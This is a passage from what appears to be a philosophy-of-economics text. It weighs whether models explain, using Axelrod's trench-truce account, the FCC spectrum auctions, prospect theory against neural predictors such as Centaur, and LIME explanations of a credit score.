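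Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile. Let *w* be the weight a player gives to the next turn compared with the present one. *w* is lower if the players might not meet again, or if they care less about later turns. Earning 3 points on every turn is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*).

Suppose the other player uses tit for tat, cooperating on the first turn and then copying the opponent's previous move. Always cooperating then earns 3/(1 − *w*), always defecting earns 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), and defecting on every other turn, starting with the first, earns 5/(1 − *w*²).

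| Weight of the next turn | Always cooperate | Defect every other turn | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 6.7 | 6 |
| 0.67 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 26.3 | 14 |

When *w* is at least two-thirds, cooperating does at least as well as the other two, and Axelrod proved that no other strategy does better. He had also held a tournament for computer programs that played the game repeatedly. Tit for tat, the simplest entry, won both that tournament and a second one with 62 entries, partly because of the opponents it faced. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, reports simulations with some 195 strategies in which those that had excelled in Axelrod's tournaments often failed against more varied opponents.

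### Why soldiers held their fire

In Axelrod's account of the trenches, the players are battalions of about a thousand men, facing each other across 100 to 400 yards of open ground. They cooperate by shooting to miss. Axelrod reasoned that weakening the enemy was always better in the short run, since it improved a battalion's chances in any later battle, but that both sides preferred quiet to being shot at. Units in most battles meet briefly, but in the trenches the same units faced each other for long periods, which made *w* high.

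Much of Ashworth's evidence fits this account. German snipers fired at the walls of cottages until they had cut a hole, which showed the British what the snipers could do if provoked. One soldier remarked that it would be easy to shell the enemy's ration wagons, but that the enemy would then do the same. Battalions changed places about every eight days, and the departing men taught the newcomers the local arrangements.

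The way the truces ended also fits. Headquarters began ordering raids on enemy trenches. Soldiers could fake a patrol, and one unit kept a coil of German wire to send in a piece whenever its commanders wanted proof. But they could not fake a raid, which produced either prisoners or casualties. Battalions could no longer choose restraint, and the truces collapsed.

### What the model leaves out

Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, went back to Ashworth's book and found that the model misses much of what he had explained. By his estimate, truces existed only about a quarter of the time, and the model does not show why they arose in some places but not in most others. Ashworth traced the difference largely to the units involved. Truces were overwhelmingly between ordinary units, because elite units had different attitudes and incentives.

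Two players who both use tit for tat never break a truce, but soldiers often did. They also tended to retaliate three for one. If both sides had kept to that rate, the sixth reply to a single shell would have been 729 shells. Axelrod suggested that exchanges didn't escalate this way because the side that started one would decline to escalate further, and because many shots missed. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is part of the game.

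The game also leaves out the moral feelings that grew up around the truces. During one quiet spell, a German salvo sent both sides diving for cover. A German soldier then climbed onto his parapet to apologise and blamed "that damned Prussian artillery". Axelrod tells this story himself, and suggests that cooperation had changed the players' payoffs by making them care about each other. Northcott and Alexandrova reply that changing the payoffs may make it a different game.

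A two-player game also cannot represent how the infantry dealt with artillery. Enemy gunners were hard to hit, so when they shelled a trench, the infantry there would ask their own gunners to shell the enemy's infantry, who then pressed the gunners on their side to stop.

Northcott and Alexandrova also argue that the model taught nobody anything new about the trenches, because the soldiers already understood its logic. One soldier wrote a short story in which British troops, ordered to raid the Germans opposite, send a man over to offer money and a stray dog in exchange for a volunteer prisoner. The Germans refuse, but offer the body of a comrade who has just died if the British call off the raid and promise him a decent burial. The British accept, and headquarters gets its proof.

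Other critics doubt that the soldiers were in a Prisoner's Dilemma at all. The political science site Good Authority makes this argument and notes that Joanne Gowa made it in a 1986 review. The objection matters because Axelrod defended his payoffs only briefly and informally. If raising his head to shoot put a soldier in more danger than staying down, holding fire was safer whatever the enemy did, and the threat of reprisal isn't needed to explain it.

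### In Axelrod's defence

Axelrod has a good answer to some of this, because his account does not depend on tit for tat. He knew that some units retaliated two or three for one, and he proved more general results about stability that cover strategies like theirs. A strategy is stable if nobody gains by switching to another when everyone else uses it. A strategy that is willing to cooperate first can be stable only if the future matters enough, and one that never defects first can be stable only if a single defection provokes it.

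He also proved that constant defection is always stable. The model therefore allows both quiet and violent sectors, which is consistent with Ashworth's finding that most of the front had no truce. But because it allows either outcome, it cannot explain why a particular sector was quiet. Explaining that still requires Ashworth's evidence about elite and ordinary units.

The raids are better evidence for Axelrod because they restricted soldiers' freedom to reward restraint with restraint, which matters in the model, and the truces then ended. Northcott and Alexandrova object that many truces broke down for other reasons, such as tunnelling under enemy trenches, and that soldiers along most of the front were already fighting before raids became common. These objections limit how much the raids explain, but they do not show that the raids made no difference.

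The soldiers' own understanding of reciprocity supports Axelrod more than his critics admit. If soldiers held their fire because they expected reprisals, the model is right about one cause of the truces, whatever else it leaves out. Their understanding does count against the claim that the model discovered something. Northcott and Alexandrova make a strong case that the model adds little to Ashworth's history, but a weaker case that it explains nothing.

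The model may help more to explain why such truces were common in this war but rare in others. Axelrod argues that in other wars the same small units seldom face each other for so long. A history of one war can also suggest this explanation, but testing it would require comparisons with other wars.

### Selling the airwaves

The truces had ended long before anyone modelled them, but in the 1990s economists had to use their models to design an auction that had not yet taken place, and a mistake could cost billions of dollars. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had given out radio spectrum licences through hearings and later by lottery. In 1993 Congress allowed it to hold auctions.

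Some spectrum auctions run by other governments had gone badly. Alexandrova and Northcott, in *Progress in Economics*, describe a New Zealand auction in which the winner paid the second-highest bid and there was no minimum price. A student bid $5 for a small-town television licence and paid nothing, because nobody else had bid. In Australia, an unknown company outbid the big broadcasters in 1993 and then defaulted. The rules required no deposit, and the resales that followed delayed pay television by nearly a year.

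The FCC wanted the licences to go to the companies that could make the best use of them. It also wanted to encourage new technology, help small businesses and prevent a few firms from buying everything. It had divided the country into 492 trading areas, each with several licences. A company that already held a licence in Chicago might pay more for one in Minneapolis than for one in Atlanta, because operating in neighbouring areas makes it easier to build a customer base and manage interference.

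An example with invented figures, in millions of dollars, shows why this makes an auction hard to design. Suppose a phone company values Chicago at 20, Minneapolis at 20, and the two together at 70. One rival wants only Chicago and another wants only Minneapolis, and each would pay 30. The company should get both, because 70 is more than the rivals' combined 60. But if it has to bid for them separately, it must offer more than 30 for each and risk ending up with only one, which is worth 20 to it. A cautious company might stop bidding at 20 for each and lose both.

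Bold bidding can also give the licences to the wrong bidder. Suppose the Chicago rival would in fact pay 45. The rivals together then value the licences at 75 and should win them. But if the company has already committed itself to paying 30 for Minneapolis, it would lose 10 by stopping there and only 5 by outbidding the rival for Chicago at about 45. It will therefore carry on and win both.

Letting companies bid for packages removes this danger but creates another. The company could offer 65 for the pair, and the rivals would then have to offer more than 65 between them to win. Each would like the other to pay the extra, so they might stop at 34 and 30 and lose, even though they value the licences more than the company does.

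Theorists understood effects like these, but the better way of bidding depended on how much more the licences were worth together, which the designers did not know. They faced the same difficulty in choosing between open and sealed bids. When several companies estimate what a licence is worth, the highest estimate is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay. Bidders who know about this "winner's curse" bid cautiously. In an open auction they can see what others offer, which reassures them and should raise prices, but also makes collusion easier. The economist John McMillan, who advised the FCC, admitted that choosing open bids was a judgement call.

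The FCC chose to sell many licences at once, in rounds of open bidding, and allowed bids on individual licences but not on packages. Companies that stopped bidding risked losing the right to bid later, though each had five waivers. The minimum increase from one round to the next was between 5 and 20 per cent. The full rules ran to more than 130 pages.

### What the experiments added

No model covered the whole auction. Most dealt with the sale of a single item and assumed perfectly rational bidders with unlimited budgets. Physicists can correct the ideal gas law with the van der Waals equation, but the auction designers had no similar way to make their models more realistic, because nobody at the time could solve a model that combined multiple items, limited budgets and imperfectly rational bidders.

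Instead, Charles Plott, an experimental economist at Caltech, and his colleagues tested the rules on people. In one kind of auction, the price rises continuously and bidders drop out until only one is left. Plott found that some stayed in just to make a rival pay more, at the risk of winning something they did not want. The resulting price bubbles were larger when bidders could tell that their rivals were still in. Hiding this information might not be enough, because bidders in the same room could hear the click of a rival's key.

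The experimenters also found that the effect of one rule often depended on the other rules and on details of the software, so they had to test whole combinations. They ran mock auctions with Caltech students, then paid the students to look for ways to wreck the auction, for example by withdrawing and starting to bid again. A second program checked the FCC software's calculations. When the real sales began, the experimenters compared how prices moved with how they had moved in the laboratory. In the laboratory they knew what each licence was worth to each bidder, so they could tell whether the right bidders had won.

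The seven auctions held between 1994 and 1996 sold several thousand licences for $20 billion, more than the government or the industry had expected. Similar licences sold for similar prices, many companies assembled licences for neighbouring areas, and there was little resale afterwards. These are signs that the licences went to the companies that valued them most. They are better evidence of a good design than the revenue, which might have been high under any sensible rules.

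### How much credit theory deserves

Many economists regard the auctions as a success for theory. McMillan and Preston McAfee, another theorist who worked on the design, wrote that the FCC had chosen a new kind of auction over familiar ones because theorists predicted it would make bidding more competitive and match licences to firms better. They quoted *Fortune* magazine, which called the result a triumph for game theory. In 2020 Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, who had helped devise the simultaneous format, won the Nobel prize in economics for their work on auctions.

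Northcott (2021), in *Economic theory and empirical science*, argues that theory supplied useful first ideas but was not the reason the design worked. Much the same theory was available in New Zealand and Australia, where the auctions failed. Switzerland's 2000 auction also failed, even though it came after the American success. It sold four licences for about a fifteenth of what the government had hoped for, after the number of bidders fell from nine to four.

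These failures show that having the theory available does not guarantee a good auction. They are weaker evidence that using it made no difference to the FCC, which hired theorists and adopted a format they had proposed. Theorists knew, for instance, why selling related licences one at a time would force bidders to guess later prices. But it took experiments to show that the chosen rules worked together.

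Current practice reflects both contributions. UNSW's *Spectrum auction design* (2020) describes an Australian market design centre that has advised the country's communications regulator and brings together game theorists, experimental economists, computer scientists and operations researchers.

### Models as open formulas

In *Making Models Count*, Alexandrova (2008) proposed that a model contributes to successes like this one by providing an open formula, a causal claim with a blank in it. Researchers have to fill in the blank with knowledge from outside the model and then test the result.

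A simple auction shows how this works. Two bidders each submit one sealed bid, and the higher bidder wins and pays that bid. Each knows what the item is worth to itself, but knows only that its value to the other is somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. If one bidder always offers half of its own value, a bid of *b* by the other, up to 50, wins with probability *b*/50. A bidder who values the item at 80 can then expect to gain

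(80 − *b*) × *b*/50,

which is greatest when *b* is 40. So if each expects the other to bid half its value, each does best to do the same.

The open formula from this model might be: "In situations of kind ___, sealed bids of this sort lead people to offer less than the item is worth to them." The model's assumptions would fill the blank, but no real auction meets them all, so an economist working for the FCC would instead fill it with facts about the actual bidders, licences and software. This turns the formula into a hypothesis that an experiment can test. If the hypothesis passes the test, it can explain what bidders do. The hypothesis doesn't include the model's false assumptions, so the explanation can meet the truth requirement.

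This resembles Lawler and Sullivan's idea of an explanation that scientists reach by using a model. It differs from Mäki's view that a model can isolate a cause that also works in the real world. Alexandrova and Northcott object that there is no evidence that economic models succeed in isolating causes, though they do not reject the possibility in principle and are not persuaded by Reiss's reasons for thinking that economic assumptions differ from Galileo's. Physicists know from experiments in other settings that two positive charges still repel each other when gravity or another force hides the effect. Northcott contrasts this with Plott's results, in which the same rule could have different effects in different auctions.

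One difficulty with using the auctions to support this account is that the experimenters tested whole sets of rules, because they could not rely on the effect of each rule separately. Their success supports the causal claim that this set of rules, run on this software, gives good results. That claim is probably true, but it explains little about why the rules work. Someone explaining why open bidding raised prices will probably still cite the winner's curse, an idea that came from the models. The experimenters would have to test that idea separately before it met Alexandrova's standard.

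### Whether the research was worth its cost

Open formulas give economists a reason to keep some models, but not to build as many as they do. Northcott (2018) argues in *The Efficiency Question in Economics* that philosophers have spent too long on whether models can explain and should ask whether building them is a good use of researchers' time. He counts almost 22,000 journal articles on the Prisoner's Dilemma since 1970, most of them theoretical. He thinks economists could have learned more by putting some of that effort into interviews, historical research, field experiments or machine learning.

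The trench truces are his example. Since Ashworth's history explains more than Axelrod's model on any plausible account of explanation, he concludes that the resources should have gone to "the history department". But Axelrod's chapter required few resources, because it relied on research that Ashworth had already published, and few of those 22,000 articles aimed to explain trench warfare. To judge the whole literature, we must also consider what it achieved elsewhere. Northcott and Alexandrova cite reviews by biologists, who had hoped that the game would explain cooperation between animals. One review found almost no convincing examples in nature, with a virus as the single exception.

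Economists have already moved away from pure theory to some extent. Northcott cites a count of articles in the five most prestigious economics journals, where the purely theoretical share fell from 57 per cent in 1983 to 19 per cent in 2011. He welcomes the change, though there is only anecdotal evidence that economists made it because they thought theory was achieving too little for the effort.

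### Why models feel explanatory

If economic models do not explain, it is puzzling that so many intelligent people think they do. In their reply to Reiss, Alexandrova and Northcott suggest several reasons for this belief, one of which is that models make phenomena less surprising.

In hindsight, people easily invent reasons for what happened. Two petrol stations in a price war look like players in a Prisoner's Dilemma to anyone who knows the game. Auction designers cannot rely on such a resemblance, because they will soon find out whether they were right.

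Reiss had argued that economists find a model credible partly because of their education, and Alexandrova and Northcott point out that economists could also find it explanatory partly for that reason. There is some evidence that the more game theory people study, the more they see social life as a set of games. It would help to know whether sociologists and political scientists who study the same events also find economic models explanatory, but Alexandrova and Northcott say that nobody knows.

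Alexandrova and Northcott also draw on the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who compared the pleasure of explaining something to an orgasm. In her view, the pleasure of explaining evolved to make people form theories, just as orgasms evolved to make them have children. Alexandrova and Northcott add that an "aha" feeling is poor evidence that someone has found an explanation, as an orgasm is poor evidence that someone has conceived. They give such feelings some weight, but less than they give experiments, and they cite the fragility of Hotelling's result as a reason for caution.

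Rosenberg (2025), in *Solving the explanation paradox*, traces the feeling to a more specific source. People explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires. They say, for example, that a woman took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Psychologists call this ability a theory of mind. Rosenberg argues that it evolved to solve a problem early humans faced, and that people now apply it well beyond the situations where it works. Rational choice models also explain behaviour this way, by expectations and preferences, so they seem convincing even when they meet no reasonable standard of scientific explanation.

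Rosenberg's proposal fits many of the models in this dispute. Hotelling's shop owners want profit and foresee each other's prices, and Akerlof's buyers suspect that sellers are hiding something. The proposal could also explain why people find these models more satisfying than a set of equations with the same predictions. But it does not by itself show that the models fail, because people can have an inborn tendency to believe something that is true. Ashworth's history also explains behaviour by what soldiers wanted, feared and expected, but he had their letters, while modellers usually assume what people believe and want. Rosenberg's argument is therefore a reason to distrust the feeling that a model explains, and to look for evidence about the people it is supposed to describe.

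### Whether the argument begs the question

Reiss accused Alexandrova and Northcott of begging the question by assuming a causal account of explanation. They had anticipated part of this charge, writing that the causal view was "common ground" they and Reiss shared. They had also considered whether the models might explain mathematically, and replied that this would still require evidence that economists usually lack. Reiss himself sketched an instrumentalist alternative, but concluded that economic models fail by that standard too.

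His objection is stronger against their treatment of intuition. They call the feeling of understanding unreliable because it often occurs when nobody has found a cause. That would not trouble someone who thinks explaining something just means making it less puzzling, but that person must accept that even the wrong diagnosis explained the lemon tree's yellow leaves.

People who intend to act on an explanation also have a practical reason to prefer the causal sense. The FCC needed to know what would happen if it allowed package bids, and it could not have learned that from a model that merely made the bidding seem less mysterious. Reiss can still say that not every explanation is a guide to action. But economists often cite models like Akerlof's when they argue about what governments should do, and for that they need the causes to be real.

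## Choices between gambles: a theory that explains against a network that predicts

Pereira (2025), in *Predictive economics*, argues that the success of machine learning has revived Friedman's view that prediction is the main test of a model. Choices between gambles are a good case for examining this view, because researchers have both a short theory of how people value gambles and large networks that predict which ones people choose.

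### The price of a long shot

Suppose a ticket gives a 5 per cent chance of winning 100 francs and otherwise pays nothing. Its average payoff is 5 francs. Experimenters ask people for the smallest certain payment they would prefer to the ticket, which is in effect the price they put on it.

In expected utility theory, the standard economic account, people multiply the value of each prize by its probability. A simple version sets the value of *z* francs at *z*^*α*. If *α* is 0.5, 100 francs have a value of 10, so a ticket with a 5% chance of winning 100 francs has a value of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. A certain 0.25 francs has the same value, so that is the ticket's price. If *α* is 2, the price is about 22 francs. In general, a ticket with probability *p* of winning 100 francs has a price of 100 × *p*^(1/*α*). The price of every such ticket is therefore below its average payoff if *α* is below 1 and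 above it if *α* is above 1.

Many people do neither. They overprice long shots and underprice near certainties. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to account for this and other departures from expected utility. It has two parts. A value function gives the worth of gains and losses measured from where the person starts, and can treat losses differently from gains. A weighting function replaces each probability with a decision weight, for which economists often use the formula

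*w*(*p*) = *δp*^*γ* / [*δp*^*γ* + (1 − *p*)^*γ*].

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, fitted these functions to prices that students in Zurich had given for gambles. They obtained *δ* = 0.5, *γ* = 0.525 and an exponent of 1.02 for gains, which makes the value function almost straight. For the ticket, *p*^*γ* is 0.207 and (1 − *p*)^*γ* is 0.973, so the weight is 0.104/1.077, or 9.6 per cent. If the function is exactly straight, the price is 9.6 francs, nearly twice the average payoff.

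| Chance of winning 100 francs | Average payoff | Expected utility, *α* = 0.5 | Expected utility, *α* = 2 | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0.25 | 22 | 9.6 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 71 | 33 |
| 95% | 95 | 90 | 97 | 70 |

Prospect theory is surely false as a description of a student's reasoning, since nobody raises 0.05 to the power of 0.525 before pricing a ticket. Machlup's driver likewise overtakes the truck without doing the calculation. But the theory could still be right about how prices depend on the odds.

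### How much of the behaviour a theory captures

The Zurich data contain 8,906 prices from 179 students for 50 gambles, half of them over losses. The students disagreed with one another, so no theory that gives one price per gamble can predict them all. To separate this disagreement from the theory's own failings, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and their co-authors define a theory's completeness as

(naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − best achievable error).

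If the naive error is 100, the theory's error 20 and the best achievable error 15, the theory is 80/85, or 94 per cent, complete. For the gambles, the naive rule prices each one at its average payoff. The best achievable rule is a lookup table that lists the average price students gave for each gamble. The researchers fitted every rule on some of the prices and tested it on the rest:

| Rule | Mean squared error | Completeness |
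|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Nearly all of prospect theory's seemingly large error comes from students pricing the same gamble differently. A network of any size could hardly do better on these gambles if it received only the prizes and the odds. Better predictions would need other information, such as how each student had priced other gambles.

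Although the lookup table is the most accurate rule here, it is the least useful for anything else because it is a list of fifty numbers and gives no price for a fifty-first gamble.

Completeness also depends on which problems the researchers choose. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a theory that some people think more steps ahead than others when they play unfamiliar games. It was 68 per cent complete on one set of games and 97 per cent on another. Each Zurich gamble has two outcomes, so the 95 per cent figure may not hold for more complicated gambles.

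### Whether the theory could have failed

Kitcher thought that a pattern of argument explains nothing if it fits every event. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) showed how to measure this fault. They generated 100 sets of random prices for the Zurich gambles over gains, requiring only that each price lie between the gamble's two prizes and that a better gamble never have a lower price than a worse one. They then fitted prospect theory to each set and divided its error by the naive rule's error. The theory's restrictiveness is the average of these ratios. A theory that can fit anything scores 0, and one that fits the random prices no better than the naive rule scores 1.

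| Version of the theory | Completeness on real prices | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Value function and weighting function | 95% | 0.29 |
| Weighting function only | 91% | 0.49 |
| Value function only (expected utility) | 18% | 0.81 |

The full theory has only three adjustable numbers, yet it gets 71 per cent of the way to a perfect fit even on random prices. Much of its success in Zurich could therefore come from flexibility, though it fits real prices better than random ones. The version without a curved value function is nearly as accurate and rules out much more, which suggests that how people distort probabilities matters most for these prices.

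The exact scores are less reliable than the ranking because they depend on which imaginary prices the researchers count as conceivable. The full theory scored between 0.17 and 0.41 under slightly different ways of drawing the random prices. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) builds a similar penalty into completeness itself by lowering a theory's score when its parameters allow many badly fitting predictions.

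A large network is far less restrictive than prospect theory because its designers make it flexible. Its accuracy on a single dataset is therefore little evidence that it captures the structure behind the data.

### Networks trained on millions of choices

Prospect theory does less well when people choose between two gambles instead of pricing one. In 2021 the psychologist Joshua Peterson and his colleagues ran what was then the largest experiment on such choices. They kept the structure of expected utility and prospect theory, but let neural networks learn the shapes of the value and weighting functions from the data. According to Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, the network version of prospect theory predicted new choices slightly better than the network version of expected utility, and it also beat prospect theory with the usual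 formulas. Liang counts choices between gambles among the problems where existing economic models fall far short of machine learning.

Unlike Peterson's networks, which worked within a theory about gambles, Centaur has no such theory built into it. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started from Llama, a language model (a network trained to predict text), and wrote out 160 psychological experiments in ordinary English, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15 per cent of Llama's total, to predict what each person chose.

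Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose choices they had left out of the training. On a geometric average, Centaur gave the option a person chose a probability of about 64 per cent. The average was about 57 per cent for models that psychologists had built for particular tasks, including a version of prospect theory, and about 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

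Centaur also predicted choices well in some modified experiments, including a version of a training task that replaced spaceships looking for treasure with magic carpets. In a set of economic games, it predicted people's moves correctly 64 per cent of the time, but those of an artificial player with matched statistics only 35 per cent of the time. This difference suggests that Centaur has learned something specific to people and does not simply fit whatever data it receives.

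Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) objects that matching what people do is no evidence of doing it in the same way. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, for example, but by different means. Binz and his co-authors trained Centaur to reproduce human choices, so its success at this is unsurprising and does not show how people make those choices.

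The critics support their argument with a test on one well-known task, in which people make two linked choices to earn a reward. Other language models that had received a description of the task but no training on it predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur. Language models without the extra training could also match people's brain scans about as closely, although Binz and colleagues had reported that training brought Centaur's internal activity closer to the brain's.

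This shows that a good match cannot identify the mechanism, because differently trained systems achieve it. The result concerns only one task out of 160, and it does not show that Centaur's mechanism is unlike ours. The same objection applies to prospect theory. Economists chose its formulas because they fit what people do, and a good fit to the Zurich prices does not show that students weigh probabilities in their heads. The theory's advantage is that its main claim, that people give small chances too much weight, is short enough for researchers to test in other ways.

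### One utility rule for risk, patience and generosity

Economists usually have separate theories for gambles, delayed payments and gifts. In *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, Aguiar (2026) tested whether a single economic theory could reproduce a network's predictions for all of them. The data came from 1,000 American adults who filled in 26 lists of choices in eight domains, including risk, time and the division of money with others. Each list has two columns of options, and a person's answer is the row at which they switch from one column to the other.

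The network was TabFM, which Google had trained on artificial tables of data. Aguiar did not train it further. For each prediction, it received the person's other choices and 100 other people's answers to the list in question.

In the first test, Aguiar hid one whole domain for each of 100 people. TabFM's predictions of the hidden answers were off by 3.54 rows on average, compared with 4.29 for guessing the median answer. When Aguiar shuffled the visible choices so that each record mixed choices from several people, the error rose to 4.55 rows. A person's choices in some domains therefore carry information about that person's choices in others.

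Aguiar then replaced the last stage of the network with an economic rule. The rule assumes that each person has an ideal switching point for every list, and that an answer is worth less to them the further it is from that point. One formula, with the same coefficients for everybody and every domain, calculates the ideal from numbers inside the network. In this second test, Aguiar hid only one list at a time. The normalised error was 0.234 for the median answer, 0.141 for the economic rule and 0.125 for the full network. Treating the network as the best achievable predictor gives

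(0.234 − 0.141) / (0.234 − 0.125) = 85 per cent.

The figure was still 78 per cent when Aguiar fitted the formula without any answers from the domain it had to predict, although the network still received its 100 examples from that domain.

So the network's predictions do not require separate rules for risk and patience. But the network does most of the processing before the economic rule applies. Prospect theory calculates a price from the odds and the prizes, whereas this rule calculates a person's ideal from the network's 2,048 internal numbers, which Aguiar does not translate into odds, dates or payments. Saying that someone switched at row seven because their ideal was near row seven explains very little. Aguiar treats as an extension a version that would start from the lotteries and dates themselves.

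### Turning a better prediction into a better theory

A network can improve a theory without becoming part of it. Liang describes doing this with Drew Fudenberg for games that people play for the first time. A machine-learning system predicted the players' moves better than the leading theories did, so they looked at the games the system got right and the theory got wrong. In those games, people had avoided risky payoffs. Adding a dislike of risk to the theory made it as accurate as the system, and the improved theory also did well on games that neither had used before.

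Other researchers search for a theory's failures directly. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan wrote a program that looks for gambles on which people are predicted to violate expected utility theory. It rediscovered the Allais paradox, a famous pair of choices in which many people violate the theory, and found violations that nobody had reported. Experiments with people then confirmed these violations. Liang notes that in all this work people still had to put the new patterns into words.

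The explanations that result contain nothing of the network, so they are model-induced explanations in Lawler and Sullivan's sense.

Theories also have an advantage when circumstances change. Liang reports that Isaiah Andrews and colleagues fitted economic theories and machine-learning systems to one set of choices under risk and tested them on another. The machine-learning systems predicted better within a set, but the theories predicted better across sets when the sets contained different gambles. Centaur's success with magic carpets shows that networks can also predict well in new circumstances, at least after training on 160 experiments.

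### Opacity or missing evidence

Emily Sullivan, Lawler's co-author, argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle to understanding the world with a network is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to its target, rather than the network's opacity. For example, someone can learn from a computer version of Schelling's checkerboard without knowing how the programmer wrote the code, but needs evidence about real families before using it to explain a real city.

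Sullivan compares two equally opaque networks. The first classifies photographs of moles as harmless or cancerous. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, so the network can help them understand which moles are dangerous. The second guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Nobody has established that the shape of a face is connected with orientation, and the network may be responding to hairstyles or how people pose. Knowing how this network works would not supply the missing evidence.

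Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that Sullivan's claim holds only for a weak kind of understanding. They argue that not understanding the networks themselves matters when scientists want to explain why something happens.

The research on games gives Sullivan some support, because Fudenberg and Liang found the players' dislike of risk by comparing the system's successes with the theory's failures, without looking inside the system. But they could do this only because the pattern was simple enough for a person to spot. Otherwise, the system's opacity would have kept them from knowing which link to test, so opacity and weak evidence are not fully separate problems.

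### Orbits without gravity

Physicists know the law that governs the motion of planets, so they can check whether a network that predicts orbits accurately has found it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On systems outside the training data, its predictions of the planets' next positions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in those positions.

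They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. When they searched for the formula that best described the network's answers, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not involve distance. For a comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

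Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had sorted each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were close together. Liu's group used continuous coordinates in a simplified version of the problem and varied how many past positions the network could use. They could read the gravitational force almost perfectly from the network's internal activity when it used two past positions. When it used 100, they could read the force less well, but the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly.

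The network that used 100 positions made the better predictions, but it was more like Kepler's description of the planets' orbits as ellipses than Newton's explanation of why they have that shape. If forecasting orbits were the only aim, it would be the better model by Friedman's test. But Newton's law can be used to work out how a planet would move if its sun were twice as heavy, and an ellipse fitted to the planet's past positions cannot. Even for the other network, finding the force in its internal activity does not prove that the network uses it to make predictions.

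### Changing the odds and changing the person

Accuracy alone explains more in the Zurich experiment than it does for planets. The experimenters set the odds and the prizes, and the same students priced every gamble. If their average price for a ticket rises when the chance of winning goes from 5 to 95 per cent, the better odds caused the rise. Even the lookup table therefore correctly shows how a change in the odds affects the price, which is much of what Woodward requires of an explanation.

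The table does not explain why the odds affect prices as they do. Prospect theory makes some progress by reducing fifty prices to a curve that also applies to new gambles, but it does not identify what makes people overweight small chances.

Aguiar's predictions across domains are different because no experimenter set the participants' attitudes to risk. If people who choose safe gambles also tend to wait for larger payments, a network can predict one habit from the other. In Hausman's terms, this correlation is enough for prediction but not for control, because persuading someone to gamble less might not make them more patient. Both habits may come from a third cause, such as a secure income.

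## A risk score and a language model: explaining a predictive system with a simpler one

When a bank's computer system turns down a loan application, the applicant wants to know why the system gave that answer, not why some people repay their debts and others don't. The system to be explained is itself a model, and it may be too complicated for anyone to follow. A common approach is to fit a much simpler model to the system's outputs and use that as the explanation. The simpler model describes the system inaccurately, since it works differently and sometimes gives a different answer. But a predictive system is far easier to experiment on than a street or a city. Anyone with access can run it again on different inputs, and its owners can also look inside and change its parts.

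### A straight line through one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, one of the most influential of these methods. It explains one decision at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting words from a message or greying out patches of a photograph, and runs the system on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the outputs, choosing the weights that make

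Σ *π*(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

as small as possible. Here *f*(*z*) is the system's output for copy *z*, *g*(*z*) is the weighted sum, and *π*(*z*) is a number that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original case. LIME also limits how many words or patches the sum may use, so that a person can take it in.

Suppose a lender multiplies *x*, an applicant's income in tens of thousands of dollars, by *y*, the number of years in the applicant's current job. Someone who earns $20,000 and has been in the job for three years scores 6. Close to this applicant, the best weighted sum is

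6 + 3(*x* − 2) + 2(*y* − 3).

| Income (*x*) | Years in job (*y*) | Lender's score | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2.1 | 3.1 | 6.51 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 18 |

The sum is nearly exact for similar applicants but a quarter too low for one with twice the income and years. Its error is (*x* − 2)(*y* − 3), which is zero if only one figure changes. Someone who checked the sum by varying income alone, and then years alone, would never discover that the lender multiplies them.

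The weights also depend on the applicant. Someone with an income of $30,000 and two years in the job also scores 6, but an extra year adds 3 points and an extra $10,000 adds 2, the reverse of the weights above. Each explanation is correct close to the case it describes. Ribeiro and his co-authors claim no more than this, and warn that a feature that matters in one case may not matter overall.

The choice of altered copies affects the weights too, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Suppose the copies' incomes and years are spread evenly from the first applicant's values to two units above them, and all the copies count equally. The best weights are then 4 and 3 instead of 3 and 2.

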